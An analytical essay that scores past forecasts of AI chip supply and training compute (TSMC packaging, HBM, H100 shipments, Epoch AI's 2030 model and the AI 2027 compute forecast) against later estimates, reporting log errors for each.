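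TSMC's own plans also repeatedly proved too low. In May 2024, AnandTech reported, TSMC announced that it would expand packaging capacity by more than 60% a year through 2026. At exactly 60% a year from the end of 2023, capacity would have reached about 37,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, but TSMC reached that level a year earlier. By October 2024, TechSpot reported, TSMC expected capacity to double in both 2024 and 2025 and still fall short of demand.

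The 2023 forecasters made their largest mistake on that last point. The third party saw little chance that CoWoS would remain a meaningful bottleneck after 2024, which implies that 25,000–30,000 wafers a month would be about enough. TSMC had capacity for roughly 70,000 at the end of 2025, and TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* still put the gap between supply and demand at about 20% early in 2026. Demand was therefore more than two and a half times what the forecast treated as sufficient. Because orders drove the expansion plans, underestimating demand also led the forecasters to underestimate supply.

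### Memory

TrendForce raised its HBM forecasts even faster than its packaging forecasts. In June 2023 it expected AI accelerators to use 290 million gigabytes of HBM that year and at least 30% more in 2024. In August it forecast, based on suppliers' current production plans, that HBM supply would grow 105% in 2024. In a later release, reposted by TechPowerUp, it put that growth at about 260%.

| TrendForce forecast of HBM growth in 2024 | Growth factor | Log difference from the last forecast |
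|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | at least 1.3x | −0.44 |
| August 2023 | 2.05x | −0.24 |
| Later release | 3.6x | n/a |

The June figure covers memory in AI accelerators and the other two cover total HBM supply, so they are only roughly comparable. The last column compares the forecasts with another forecast, because there is no good public count of the gigabytes shipped in 2024. Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars rather than gigabytes, and it estimates that the market tripled between the first and fourth quarters of 2024. Part of that increase came from a shift to more expensive memory, but volume growth of only 30% is still hard to believe.

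Memory makers needed 9 to 12 months to install and test new lines for making the vertical connections through stacked memory. In August 2023 TrendForce therefore expected most of the new capacity to be ready by the second quarter of 2024. Later decisions could still change capacity in the second half of that year.

According to the later release, manufacturers made those investments because of HBM's high price and profitability, and HBM was expected to use 14% of the industry's DRAM capacity by the end of 2024. HBM is made from DRAM, the ordinary kind of memory, so manufacturers could switch some existing lines to HBM instead of building every line from scratch, though they would then make less memory for everything else. A forecaster who counts only the capacity already making HBM will miss the capacity that could be switched to it. Logic wafer capacity can be switched between products in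 the same way.

### Counting H100s

JPMorgan's chip forecasts were too high, although chip forecasts should also have been too low if packaging limited output. In August 2023 it expected TSMC to make 1.8–1.9 million H100s that year and to supply Nvidia with 4.1–4.2 million in 2024. Nvidia sold about 1.0 million in 2023, counting the H800, and 2.7 million in 2024, counting the H200. The base-10 log errors are +0.27 for 2023 and +0.19 for 2024.

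Both sales figures are estimates, but Jensen Huang's count of 4 million H100s and H200s shipped outside China by October 2025 supports them. JPMorgan's figures for the two years total 6 million by the end of 2024, ten months before the date of Huang's count.

The same analysts' forecasts were about 23% too low for wafer capacity at the end of 2024 and about 54% too high for chips that year. The steps from the wafer forecast to the chip forecast can be partly reconstructed. If capacity rose steadily from 12,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to JPMorgan's 29,000 a year later, the total for 2024 would be 246,000 wafers. If Nvidia also kept the 60% share of CoWoS demand that JPMorgan gave it for 2023, it would have had to get about 28 H100s from each of its wafers to make 4.15 million.

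The same ratios, applied to the capacity TSMC is now thought to have had, give about 5.2 million H100s in 2024, nearly twice the number sold. Chips ship eight weeks after packaging, so many of those sold in 2024 were packaged when capacity was smaller, which lowers the estimate by about 15%. Nvidia also packaged other products, including Blackwell chips towards the end of the year, and new packaging lines rarely start at full output. The available figures don't show how much each of these factors mattered, but an accurate forecast of packaging capacity could still have given a poor forecast of H100 supply.

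SemiAnalysis came closer. In July 2023 Patel and colleagues wrote that Nvidia would ramp up to more than 400,000 H100s a quarter. They did not publicly say when, and SemiAnalysis sold its detailed quarterly estimates to subscribers, so the claim is hard to score. Nvidia averaged about 675,000 H100s and H200s a quarter in 2024. In August 2023 Patel and Nishball predicted in *Google Gemini Eats The World* that there would be more than 3.5 million H100s in the world by the end of 2024. Sales in 2023 and 2024 totaled about 3.7 million, which gives the forecast a log error of −0.02.

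JPMorgan and SemiAnalysis published these numbers within two weeks of each other, and the numbers differ by a factor of 1.7. That gap between the chip forecasts was as large as many of the errors in the wafer forecasts.

### The claim that Google would pass GPT-4 a hundredfold

In the same article, Patel and Nishball made the much bolder prediction that Google was on pace to exceed GPT-4's total pre-training compute fivefold before the end of 2023 and had a clear path to a larger multiple by the end of 2024 "given their current infrastructure buildout".

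Copies of the article give different figures for the larger multiple. Patel and Nishball's own page gives 20x, as does an older copy, SemiAnalysis' *Google Gemini Eats The World*. The passage reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Google Gemini Eats The World* has 100x. SemiAnalysis probably published 100x first and then lowered it, since someone copying a passage has little reason to change a number. The difference matters because one figure was nearly right and the other was far off.

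Both numbers were based on chip counts. A chart in the article projected how many advanced chips Google and OpenAI would add each quarter. Patel and Nishball assumed that OpenAI's GPU count would quadruple in two years. For Google, they counted only new TPUv5 chips, leaving out the TPUv4s and GPUs it already had. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, mocked the chart as Google's "internal marketing/recruiting chart". Patel replied that the data came from a Google supplier and that SemiAnalysis had made the chart, according to Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Rages at Report That Google's New AI Crushes GPT-4*.

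Taking GPT-4 as 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and assuming a 90-day run at 40% utilisation, the three multiples require:

| Claim | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s needed | Log error against the largest known run by that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x by the end of 2023 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 32,000 | +0.3 |
| 20x by the end of 2024 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 129,000 | +0.9 |
| 100x by the end of 2024 | 2 × 10²⁷ | 643,000 | +1.6 |

Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra had the largest known training run at both dates, at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 2.5 times the estimate for GPT-4. Both estimates are uncertain enough that a true ratio of five is quite possible, so the first claim may have been correct. The comparison for the second date is also uncertain because Google released other Gemini models around then that have no firm compute estimate. It could have trained a much larger model than Gemini 1.0 Ultra without outsiders knowing.

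The 20x forecast was close if applied to the frontier rather than to Google. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used 20 times GPT-4's compute on the later estimate, and it must have finished training some time before its release. But no model with a public estimate has come near 100x, and the largest, Grok 4, is at 25x.

Patel and Nishball hedged by writing that the path was clear and by doubting whether Google would release such models in a useful form. Even the 100x claim may have been true as a statement of what Google's chips allowed. It needed the equivalent of 643,000 H100s, about 9% of the world's stock at the end of 2024. Google designs its own chips, and Patel and Nishball called it the most compute-rich company in the world, so it probably had that much compute by then or soon after.

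Google would have had to use all 643,000 chips in one run for three months, leaving few or none for its products, cloud customers or experiments. Using a fifth of them for the final run would have given 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 20x. The two versions of the claim therefore differ by a factor of five, which matches the difference between using all the chips and using a fifth of them, although there is no evidence that SemiAnalysis revised the number for that reason.

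Assuming that available chips will go into one run makes a forecast of training compute too high, whereas underestimating TSMC's packaging expansion makes it too low. Better data from factories won't correct the first error.

### How much compute goes into a final run

The best evidence on the run fraction comes from Epoch AI. It estimated that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and in 2026 it found that final training runs take less than 30% of the compute developers use for research.

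OpenAI's figures allow a rough check. GPT-4.5's estimated 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP is about 280 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $560 million, or 11% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI is thought to have spent on research compute in 2024. The share would be 6% at $1 an hour and 22% at $4, so it is below 30% at all three prices.

A supply-chain forecast can't use these percentages directly, because they are shares of a whole year's compute. The formula for a single run multiplies by the run's length, so it needs the share of chips the run uses while it lasts. For example, a run that takes 20% of a year's research compute and lasts three months occupies 80% of the research chips during those months. A forecaster who used 20% would estimate the run at a quarter of its actual size.

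Training GPT-4.5 with 280 million H100-hours over 90 days would take about 129,000 H100s. OpenAI's 0.6 GW in 2024 could power about 430,000, so the run would have used 30% of them, or a larger share if it took place before OpenAI reached that capacity. For GPT-5, at 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same calculation gives only 19,000 H100s, about 4% of the 500,000 GPUs that Josh You estimated OpenAI had at the start of 2025.

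On these estimates, the run fraction fell by a factor of about eight between two successive flagship models, while OpenAI's supply of chips was growing quickly. This drop of 0.9 log units is more than twice the largest packaging error in the table for the end of 2024. It depends on the later estimate for GPT-4.5. If Epoch AI's first figure of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP was right, GPT-4.5 used about 5% of OpenAI's chips and the fraction hardly changed. The 2023 claim of a path to 20x would then be much further from what OpenAI did.

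## Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of what chip supply would allow by 2030

Forecasters in 2023 tried to estimate how many chips TSMC and Nvidia could deliver within a year or two. In August 2024, in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Epoch AI examined whether there would be enough chips, electricity and data for training compute to keep growing about 4x a year until 2030. It extrapolated the trend to estimate the size of the largest training run in 2030, and used a supply-chain model to check whether the industry could make enough chips for it.

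Extrapolating the trend gave a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. The chip supply model gave a median of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with an 80% interval from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a log scale, there is about a one-in-five chance that chip supply alone would keep the largest run below the trend.

The chip model's near-term inputs have been fairly accurate, and most of their errors were underestimates. Its weak part is the assumption about how much of the world's computing power one developer would put into a single training run. Nearly all the spare capacity in the median estimate depends on that assumption.

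### The run that the trend called for

Epoch AI started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and extended it for six years at 4.1x a year (the rate for notable models in its fitted trend), which gives 1.8 × 10²⁹ before rounding. Llama was not the largest model of its time, so the projection starts low. After one year it reaches 1.6 × 10²⁶, about a third of the estimate for Grok 4, a log error of −0.5. The low start matters less for 2030, because the largest training run now has to grow only 3.3x a year from Grok 4 to reach 2 × 10²⁹ by mid-2030.

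About 16 million H100s could perform 2 × 10²⁹ operations in six months at 40% utilisation, and Epoch AI rounded this to almost 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e). It assumed that developers will train in 8-bit numbers; 16-bit training would take twice as many chips. If one developer could get about a fifth of the industry's output, the industry would have to make nearly 100 million H100e. Epoch AI estimated that 1.5 to 3.5 million existed at the start of 2024. It also estimated that a cluster for such a run would cost around $200 billion, and left open whether anyone would pay for it.

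Epoch AI expected electricity to run short before chips. It estimated that the 2030 training run would need about 6 GW, and that a developer could probably get 1–5 GW at one campus or 2–45 GW across several American sites. That much power would allow runs of roughly 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. After combining the limits from power, chips, data and communication delays, Epoch AI concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible.

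The limit from chips alone is 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The combined limit happens to equal the trend, so the same number appears in the analysis as both a prediction and a ceiling.

### Rebuilding the chip estimate

Epoch AI drew each input from a probability distribution and ran a simulation. A hand calculation with one middle value for each input gives nearly the same answer:

1. Nvidia ships 2 million H100s in 2024, the top of the range Epoch AI expected.
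2. Output then grows 60% a year, roughly the middle of Epoch AI's range of 30–100%, and chips get 44% faster each year. The computing power sold therefore grows 2.3x a year.
3. By the middle of 2030, the chips sold since the start of 2024 add up to about 350 million H100e.
4. One developer owns 33% of them and uses 80% of its share for training, which leaves 26% of the total, or about 90 million H100e.
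5. At 40% utilisation for 4.2 months, the middle of the range of two to nine months, they perform about 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Epoch AI's medians were 100 million H100e and 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The hand calculation leaves out Google's chips and everything sold before 2024, so the close match doesn't mean the simulation used exactly these values.

Epoch AI based its growth range on industry forecasts and recent capacity growth. TSMC expected demand for AI servers to grow 50% a year, and AMD expected 70%. After allowing for rising prices, Epoch AI converted these forecasts into about 35% and 60% more chips a year. TSMC's CoWoS capacity had recently grown 30–100% a year, and SK Hynix expected demand for HBM to grow 60% a year.

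To estimate the developer share, Epoch AI compared the chips that the largest companies held at the start of 2024. It thought a single company might own 10–40% of the world's data-center GPUs. Google probably had the most, and Epoch AI's best guess for its share was 33%, with a range of 20–50%. Taking 80% of that for training gives 26%, with a range of 16–40%.

Epoch AI also treated the supply of logic wafers as a limit on chip output. It used TSMC's revenue and estimated wafer prices to estimate that the company was making about 2.2 million wafers a year on its 5 and 3 nanometre processes, its two most advanced, in early 2024. The uncertainty range was wide, at about 1.2 to 4 million a year. TSMC's total wafer capacity had grown 8% a year between 2014 and 2023, while its capital spending grew 15% a year. If spending growth rose to 50%, the same ratio would imply capacity growth of 27%. Epoch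 AI assumed that production of leading-edge wafers would grow 5–20% a year, which gives a cumulative total of 10 to 37 million wafers by 2030. It assumed that data-center GPUs would get about 20% of them, or 2.0 to 7.4 million.

A wafer yields about 28 working H100 dies, so the middle path above would require 2.4 million wafers. That is near the bottom of the range, and Epoch AI found that the wafer cap had little effect on its results.

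The fastest path is harder to reconcile with the wafer supply. If output doubled every year, the industry would need 128 million H100-sized chips in 2030 alone, or 4.6 million wafers. That would be about 70% of TSMC's leading-edge output that year, even if that output had grown 20% a year since 2024. Epoch AI considered a case in which TSMC gave all its capacity at 5 nanometres and below to GPUs until 2030, and found that this would allow training runs of 10³⁰ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. It treated this as an upper bound and left it out of the main estimate.

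### Why the range is fifty-fold

Three inputs account for most of the distance between 10²⁹ and 5 × 10³⁰.

| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock in mid-2030, with output growing 30% or 100% a year | 130 million H100e | 1.03 billion H100e | about 8 |
| Share of the stock that one developer can use for training | 16% | 40% | 2.5 |
| Length of the run | 2 months | 9 months | 4.5 |

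On a logarithmic scale, growth in chip output accounts for nearly half of the spread, run length for a third and the developer's share for a fifth. Growth matters most because it compounds for six years. Multiplying the two low values for chips gives 21 million H100e, and multiplying the two high values gives 410 million, close to Epoch AI's published range of 20 to 400 million.

If all three inputs reached their extremes together, the range would be about ninety-fold. If the inputs were independent, that would rarely happen, and a simulation of these three alone would give a range of about fifteen-fold. Some of the extra width in Epoch's range must come from other uncertain inputs, such as the speed of future chips.

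Part of the range's width probably also comes from how Epoch AI linked run length to chip growth. It reasoned that developers would train for longer if chips were scarce, which would make the two uncertainties partly cancel. But its published list of correlations gives the link as +0.5, which pairs long runs with plentiful chips and makes the range noticeably wider than a negative correlation would. The endpoints fit a positive correlation, since a run of 10²⁹ FLOP on 20 million H100e takes about two and a half months and one of 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP on 400 million takes about six.

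### What has happened to supply since

Several of the supply figures can be compared with later estimates. The table uses midpoints where there is a range.

| Quantity | Figure in the 2024 analysis | Later estimate | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS capacity, end of 2024 (wafers a month) | 33,000–35,000 | 35,000–40,000 | −0.04 |
| CoWoS capacity, end of 2025, after 60% growth | about 54,000 | 65,000–75,000 | −0.11 |
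| H100s shipped in 2024 | 1.5–2 million | 2.7 million, including H200s | −0.19 |
| Growth of the HBM market in 2025 | 1.6x | 1.9x | −0.08 |

The CoWoS figure for the end of 2024 was easy to predict because it was only four months ahead. The 60% figure was TSMC's own plan. The HBM outcome comes from Micron's market estimates of $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025, which Epoch AI used in its later work on chip components. Epoch AI took its H100 figure from outside projections, and it was as far below the outcome as JPMorgan's forecast of a year earlier had been above it.

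All four errors are underestimates, like those in the 2023 packaging forecasts, but much smaller. CoWoS capacity also grew faster than the model's main range, which had a maximum of 2x a year. It rose from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, or 2.2x a year.

The model's growth rate for computing power, which works out to between 1.9x and 2.9x, was close to the actual rate. Sales of AI chips, in H100e, grew about 2.5x in 2025, and Epoch AI puts the growth in newly installed compute at 2.7x. The starting level was the larger problem, at least in the hand calculation, because 2 million H100s was well below the 5.3 million H100e that all chip designers sold in 2024. Multiplying 2 million by 2.3 gives 4.6 million for 2025, compared with actual sales of about 13 million, a log error of −0.45.

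### The judgement about wafers

Epoch AI estimated that 2 million H100s would use only about 5% of TSMC's 5-nanometre capacity in 2024, and concluded that packaging and memory would limit output, rather than wafer production. This was right for 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 12% of the world's 3- to 5-nanometre wafers that year.

Logic supply was also larger than the model's middle values implied. The later work estimates world output for chips produced in 2025 at 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, of which TSMC made about 90%, or roughly 3 million. Growth of 5–20% from the 2024 starting point would have put TSMC's output at 2.3 to 2.6 million.

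But the share going to AI was rising quickly. Twelve percent of 3.35 million wafers is about 400,000. The 2 million H100s of 2024 needed about 71,000, although that figure covers one product, while the 400,000 covers four companies and their inventories. If AI chips' use of wafers doubled in a year while total output grew 20%, their share would rise from 12% to 20%. Epoch AI had assumed that the share would average 20% through 2030. Wafers for 3-nanometre chips were already scarce in 2026.

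The model probably also underestimated the wafers needed for each unit of computing power. It combined growth in the number of dies with a 44% yearly gain in chip performance, but some of that gain comes from putting more silicon in each package. A Blackwell chip has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100 but uses two processor dies, so each die provides only about 1.25 times as much as an H100, compared with the 2.1 times that two years of 44% growth would have given. Epoch AI noted that chips with several dies would make the number of chips grow more slowly than the number of dies, but did not adjust its performance assumption to account for this.

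In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI considered it plausible that AI chips would one day dominate production at the most advanced factories, but left this scenario out of its main estimate. Apple used around 90% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2023, and Nvidia's profit margins might let it outbid Apple.

### Testing the 80% training share

The 80% figure came from a short argument about how developers divide compute between training models and running them for users, which is called inference. The argument begins with a reason to use similar amounts for each. According to *AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch AI study that Google DeepMind commissioned, a developer that uses ten times as much compute for training can use roughly a tenth as much for inference and keep the same quality of output. A developer using 100 units for inference and 1 for training could therefore get the same results with 10 of each,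 reducing its total from 101 to 20.

The 2024 analysis then accounted for growth in training compute. Suppose that in 2029 a developer uses one unit of compute to train its models and one unit to run them. If training compute grows 4x by 2030, training the 2030 models takes four units, while running the 2029 models still takes one. Training then uses four of the five units, or 80%.

Spending data put training's share of compute below the 2024 assumption. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, plus $1 billion on research compute that it spread over several years, so training and research made up about 70% of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and development and inference in 2025. Epoch AI also relays reports that Anthropic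 spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, and the reported profit margin implies about $2.7 billion on inference, which makes training 60%. *AI in 2030* puts inference at 60–80% of compute across the large developers it examined, close to the reverse of the 2024 assumption.

Epoch AI's split between training and inference overstated training's share of compute by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.6 for OpenAI and Anthropic. Counting all training compute as one run caused a larger error. Epoch AI mentioned that developers would need chips for experiments, but it subtracted only inference compute in its calculation.

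Denain and Wu (2026) estimated this gap in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They found that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. Using stock-market filings, they got 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. They matched each company's spending to the models it released a quarter later and converted operations into dollars using assumed rental prices and utilisation, so the error bars are wide.

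If OpenAI had put the whole 9.6% of its R&D compute for the year into a single three-month run, the run would have used about 38% of its R&D chips during those months, or about 27% of all its chips. The 27% is a high estimate, since the 9.6% covers more than one model, but it is still only a third of the 80% in the 2024 analysis, a log error of about +0.5.

One defence of the 80% figure is that Epoch AI was estimating what would be possible. A developer that badly wanted the largest model could devote most of a new cluster to training it for a few months, then use the same chips to serve customers, an option Epoch AI described in its discussion of power. On that reading, 80% is the share a determined developer could devote to the model, and 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP is an estimate for a developer willing to stop most of its other work.

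### How much capacity is left over

The developer's share was also somewhat high. Google's 33% was the share of chips owned by the whole company, and its AI laboratory has to share them with Google's cloud customers and other products. Epoch AI estimates that Google still owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind had access to about 1.6 million H100e and OpenAI to about 1.7 million, each around 10% of the computing power in operation.

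If a developer has 11% of the world's chips and uses 27% of them in its final run, that run uses about 3% of the world total, compared with 26% in the 2024 analysis. If only this share changes, the middle path's 350 million H100e would support a run of about 10²⁹ FLOP, half of what the trend requires.

The larger supply of chips makes up for some of this. There were about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expects installed computing power to keep growing 2.3x a year. At that rate there would be about 850 million by the middle of 2030, and 3% of them, running for 4.2 months, would perform 2.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is almost exactly on trend and a quarter of the original median. Together, the two corrections leave the conclusion largely unchanged but remove the 4.5x margin. A developer could restore it by acquiring a larger share of the world's chips or by using more of its own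 for one run.

A feasibility estimate is also harder to score than a forecast. If the largest training run of 2030 uses less than 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the chip model could still be right, because developers may not have wanted a larger run. For example, Epoch AI calculated in its 2024 analysis that a developer with a quarter of 2 million H100s could perform 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in six months. The largest known run by the middle of 2025, Grok 4, used about a twelfth of that. The figure would have a log error of +1.1 if scored as a forecast, even though it was a sound estimate of what the chips could do.

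### How two later reports used the result

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, cites Epoch AI's work for the claim that chip production would allow training runs with 100,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030. It compares this with the 10,000-fold increase that current growth implies, and concludes that chip supply is unlikely to stop the trend before 2030 if investment continues. It also repeats the 10–40% developer share.

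The *Safety Report*'s comparison makes the margin over the trend look wider than Epoch AI's median does. The median, 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, is 45,000 times GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The report's factor of 100,000 is the nearest power of ten and is within Epoch AI's published range of 5,000 to 250,000, but it is more than twice the median. The report also omits the uncertainty, including the fact that the low end of the range is below the trend.

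The *Safety Report* also gives two other growth figures that are hard to reconcile. According to its summary for the section, the compute of the largest runs could grow 125-fold by 2030 without meeting hard limits, but according to the main text, growth of 5x a year would make it about 3,000 times today's. At 5x a year, compute grows 125-fold in three years and about 3,000-fold in five. Starting from Grok 4, the two figures would mean runs of 6 × 10²⁸ and 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The smaller is well below the trend's 2 × 10²⁹, and the larger is above the chip model's median.

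In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI relied mainly on trend extrapolation, which put training compute at 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, and gave chip supply a smaller role. It assumed the trend would continue unless there was a clear reason for it to stop, and found none in chip production. Individual frontier runs used about 2.5% of installed capacity while they were operating, so Epoch AI thought they had room to grow 4–5x a year while total capacity grew 2.3x.

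Chip supply leaves room for training compute to grow 4x a year for five years, but not 5x a year. If training runs stay about the same length, as *AI in 2030* suggests they will, growth of 4x a year would raise a run's share of the world's installed capacity from 2.5% to 40% after five years. At 5x a year, the run would need about 120%. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP would be much easier to supply, because it needs only about 200 times Grok 4's compute. Under the 2024 estimate's assumptions about 8-bit numbers, utilisation and a run of 4.2 months, it would take about 11 million H100 equivalents, or a little over 1% of the stock expected in mid-2030.

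## The AI 2027 compute forecast of April 2025

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress through the end of 2027. Its hardware numbers come from Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supply-chain model that runs from packaging lines to individual training runs. The model has a figure for almost every step, so it can be scored in more detail than the earlier forecasts.

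Dean's forecast of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 was about 10% too low, and his forecast for OpenAI's chips was even closer. The training runs he forecast were probably several times too large.

### From packaging lines to 100 million H100e

Dean split growth in computing power into better chips and more chips. For better chips, he extended Epoch AI's historical trend of 1.35x a year and checked it against Nvidia's plans. He expected Nvidia's Rubin chip, released three years after the H100, to be six times as fast. About 2.4x of the gain would come from using more silicon in each chip, and the remaining 2.5x, or 1.35x a year, from faster silicon. Epoch AI's 2024 model did not separate the gain from more silicon from the gain from faster silicon, so it probably underestimated how many wafers future chips would need.

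Dean assumed that packaging and high-bandwidth memory would limit growth in the number of chips. TSMC's plans and SK Hynix's demand forecast both implied growth of 1.6x a year. Dean expected packaging and memory to grow faster, at a raw rate of 2x a year, because production lines for both reportedly grew about 2.5x in 2024. He then divided by 1.2 each year to get about 1.65x, because newer chips are harder to package and taller memory stacks are harder to make.

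> growth in computing power = 1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.25x a year

At that rate, the 10 million H100e that Dean thought existed in March 2025 would become about 93 million by December 2027, which he rounded to 100 million. His yearly path was:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made, by area (million H100-sized chips) | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Speed per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
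| Computing power made (million H100e) | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| World stock at year-end (million H100e) | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |

The third row is the product of the first two. Only the 2027 column depends on the scenario's assumptions about AI progress. Dean raised that year's speed from 2.2 to 2.4 because he expected AI systems to help design chips by then. Without that change, 2027 output would be 55 million H100e instead of 60 million.

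### The leading company and its training runs

Dean expected a few AI developers to take a growing share of the world's chips. He estimated that OpenAI, his example of a leading company, had about 5% at the end of 2024, and he projected that its share would grow about 1.5x a year to 15–20% by the end of 2027. Since he also expected the total stock to grow 2.25x a year, the leading company's compute would grow 3.4x a year, or about 40x in three years.

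To get training runs, he multiplied the world's stock by the company's share and by the fraction of its chips used for training. The models are the fictional ones in the scenario:

| Model | Training period | World stock (million H100e) | Company's share | Used for training | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 – May 2025 | 10 | 6% | 40% | 10²⁷ |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 – Feb 2026 | 18 | 9% | 40% | 4 × 10²⁷ |
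| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 – Mar 2027 | 38 | 14% | 36% | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Agent-3 | Mar – Aug 2027 | 60 | 16% | 24% | 10²⁸ more |
| Agent-4 | Aug – Dec 2027 | 80 | 18% | 20% | 10²⁸ more |

Agent-1's share, for example, is 18 million × 9% × 40%, or about 650,000 H100e. At 30% utilisation for seven months, these perform 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The last two rows list additional training compute because Dean expected developers to stop large pre-training runs in 2027 and keep training the model they already had.

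He described the sections on chip production and distribution as informed forecasts, largely independent of the scenario, but called the section on how a company divides its compute "a best guess".

### Did the errors cancel?

Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, so Dean's forecast of 18 million has a log error of −0.05. The total is probably a little higher, because Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to 16.5 million through September, and *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a chart on the data-visualisation site Voronoi, implies about 4.5 million more in the fourth quarter. If the total is 21 million, the error is −0.07.

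The steps behind the total were less accurate:

| | Dean (million H100e) | Epoch AI (million H100e) | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at end of 2023 | 4 | 1.6 | +0.40 |
| Output in 2024 | 5 | 5.3 | −0.03 |
| Stock at end of 2024 | 8.5 | 6.9 | +0.09 |
| Output in 2025 | 11 | about 13 | −0.07 |
| Growth of the stock in 2025 | 2.1x | 2.9x | −0.14 |
| Stock at end of 2025 | 18 | about 20 | −0.05 |

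Dean's starting figure for 2025 was too high and his growth rate for the stock was too low, and the two errors mostly cancelled. Had he started from 6.9 million and kept his growth rate of 2.1x, he would have forecast 14.6 million, a log error of −0.14. The forecast of 18 million therefore makes the model look about three times as accurate as its growth rate was.

The two errors have a common cause, though, because an inflated starting stock also makes growth look slower. Dean counted about 2.4 million H100e too many from before 2024, 0.3 million too few made in 2024 and about 2 million too few made in 2025. He also assumed that chips last about four years, and his totals imply that about 2 million H100e had retired by the end of 2025, whereas Epoch AI subtracts none. Together these differences produce the shortfall of 2 million. The extra old chips and the retirements nearly offset each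 other, so most of the shortfall comes from his low figure for 2025 output.

The extra old chips came from two rough guesses. Dean assumed that 2 million H100e existed before 2023, equal to more than 6 million of Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor. That is about nine times Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's sales in 2022. He also thought that companies other than Nvidia, mostly Google, supplied 0.8 million H100e in 2023. Epoch AI's estimate for Google that year is about 0.2 million, though it has no 2023 data for Amazon, AMD or Huawei.

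Output in 2025 is the fairest test, since it was the only one of these quantities that was still mostly in the future when Dean made his forecast. His figure of 11 million was about 15% below the outcome. His raw growth rate for packaging held up well. TSMC's capacity rose about 1.9x during 2025, much closer to his 2x than to TSMC's planned 1.6x. The shortfall came from his allowance for packaging getting harder, without which he would have forecast 13.5 million. Packaging may still have become harder, because the extra output could have come from somewhere else, such as chips that yielded more compute per wafer than he expected.

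### Two definitions of an H100e

Dean and Epoch AI both measure chips in H100-equivalents (H100e) but define them differently. Dean used total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Epoch AI compares peak speeds on 8-bit numbers. The two definitions usually agree because most chips run twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. Google's older TPU v4 does not, so it counts as 0.14 H100e under Epoch AI's definition but would count as about twice that under Dean's. Few chips like this remain important, so the effect is small.

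Dean's minimum chip size matters more. He counted only chips with at least about a quarter of an H100's performance, but Epoch AI's data include several below that size, such as Google's TPU v5e (about 0.2 H100e), Amazon's first Trainium chips and the H20, Nvidia's slower chip for China. Together these smaller chips make up about 0.8 million of the 6.9 million H100e that Epoch AI counts at the end of 2024. Leaving them out would lower the comparison figure to 6.1 million and raise the log error in Dean's starting stock from +0.09 to +0.14. At the end of 2025 they make up less than 5% of the total, so the same adjustment would lower Epoch AI's 20 million to about 19 million, even closer to his forecast.

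The different definitions therefore make Dean's starting point look worse and his endpoint look better. He may not have applied the minimum strictly, since he worked partly from spending and shipment totals that may have included smaller chips.

### OpenAI's chips

Dean's estimate of OpenAI's capacity had the same pattern of errors on a smaller scale. He used reports of OpenAI's cloud spending to estimate that it rented about 250,000 H100s on average in 2024 and had 460,000 by the end of the year. Epoch AI puts the year-end figure at 386,000, so his was 19% too high (a log error of +0.08). He then forecast 3.4x growth, to 1.56 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate is 1.74 million (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million), which implies growth of about 4.5x. The final log error is −0.05. His separate figure of 9% of 18 million, or 1.62 million, has an error of −0.03.

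Dean estimated OpenAI's share at 9%, and on Epoch AI's numbers the company had 8.7% of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025. (Its share of chips already installed was higher.) The agreement is reassuring because the two estimates came from different evidence. Dean relied on spending, while Epoch AI, according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, converted OpenAI's disclosed power capacity into chips by assuming that OpenAI bought Nvidia's models in the same proportions as the rest of the market.

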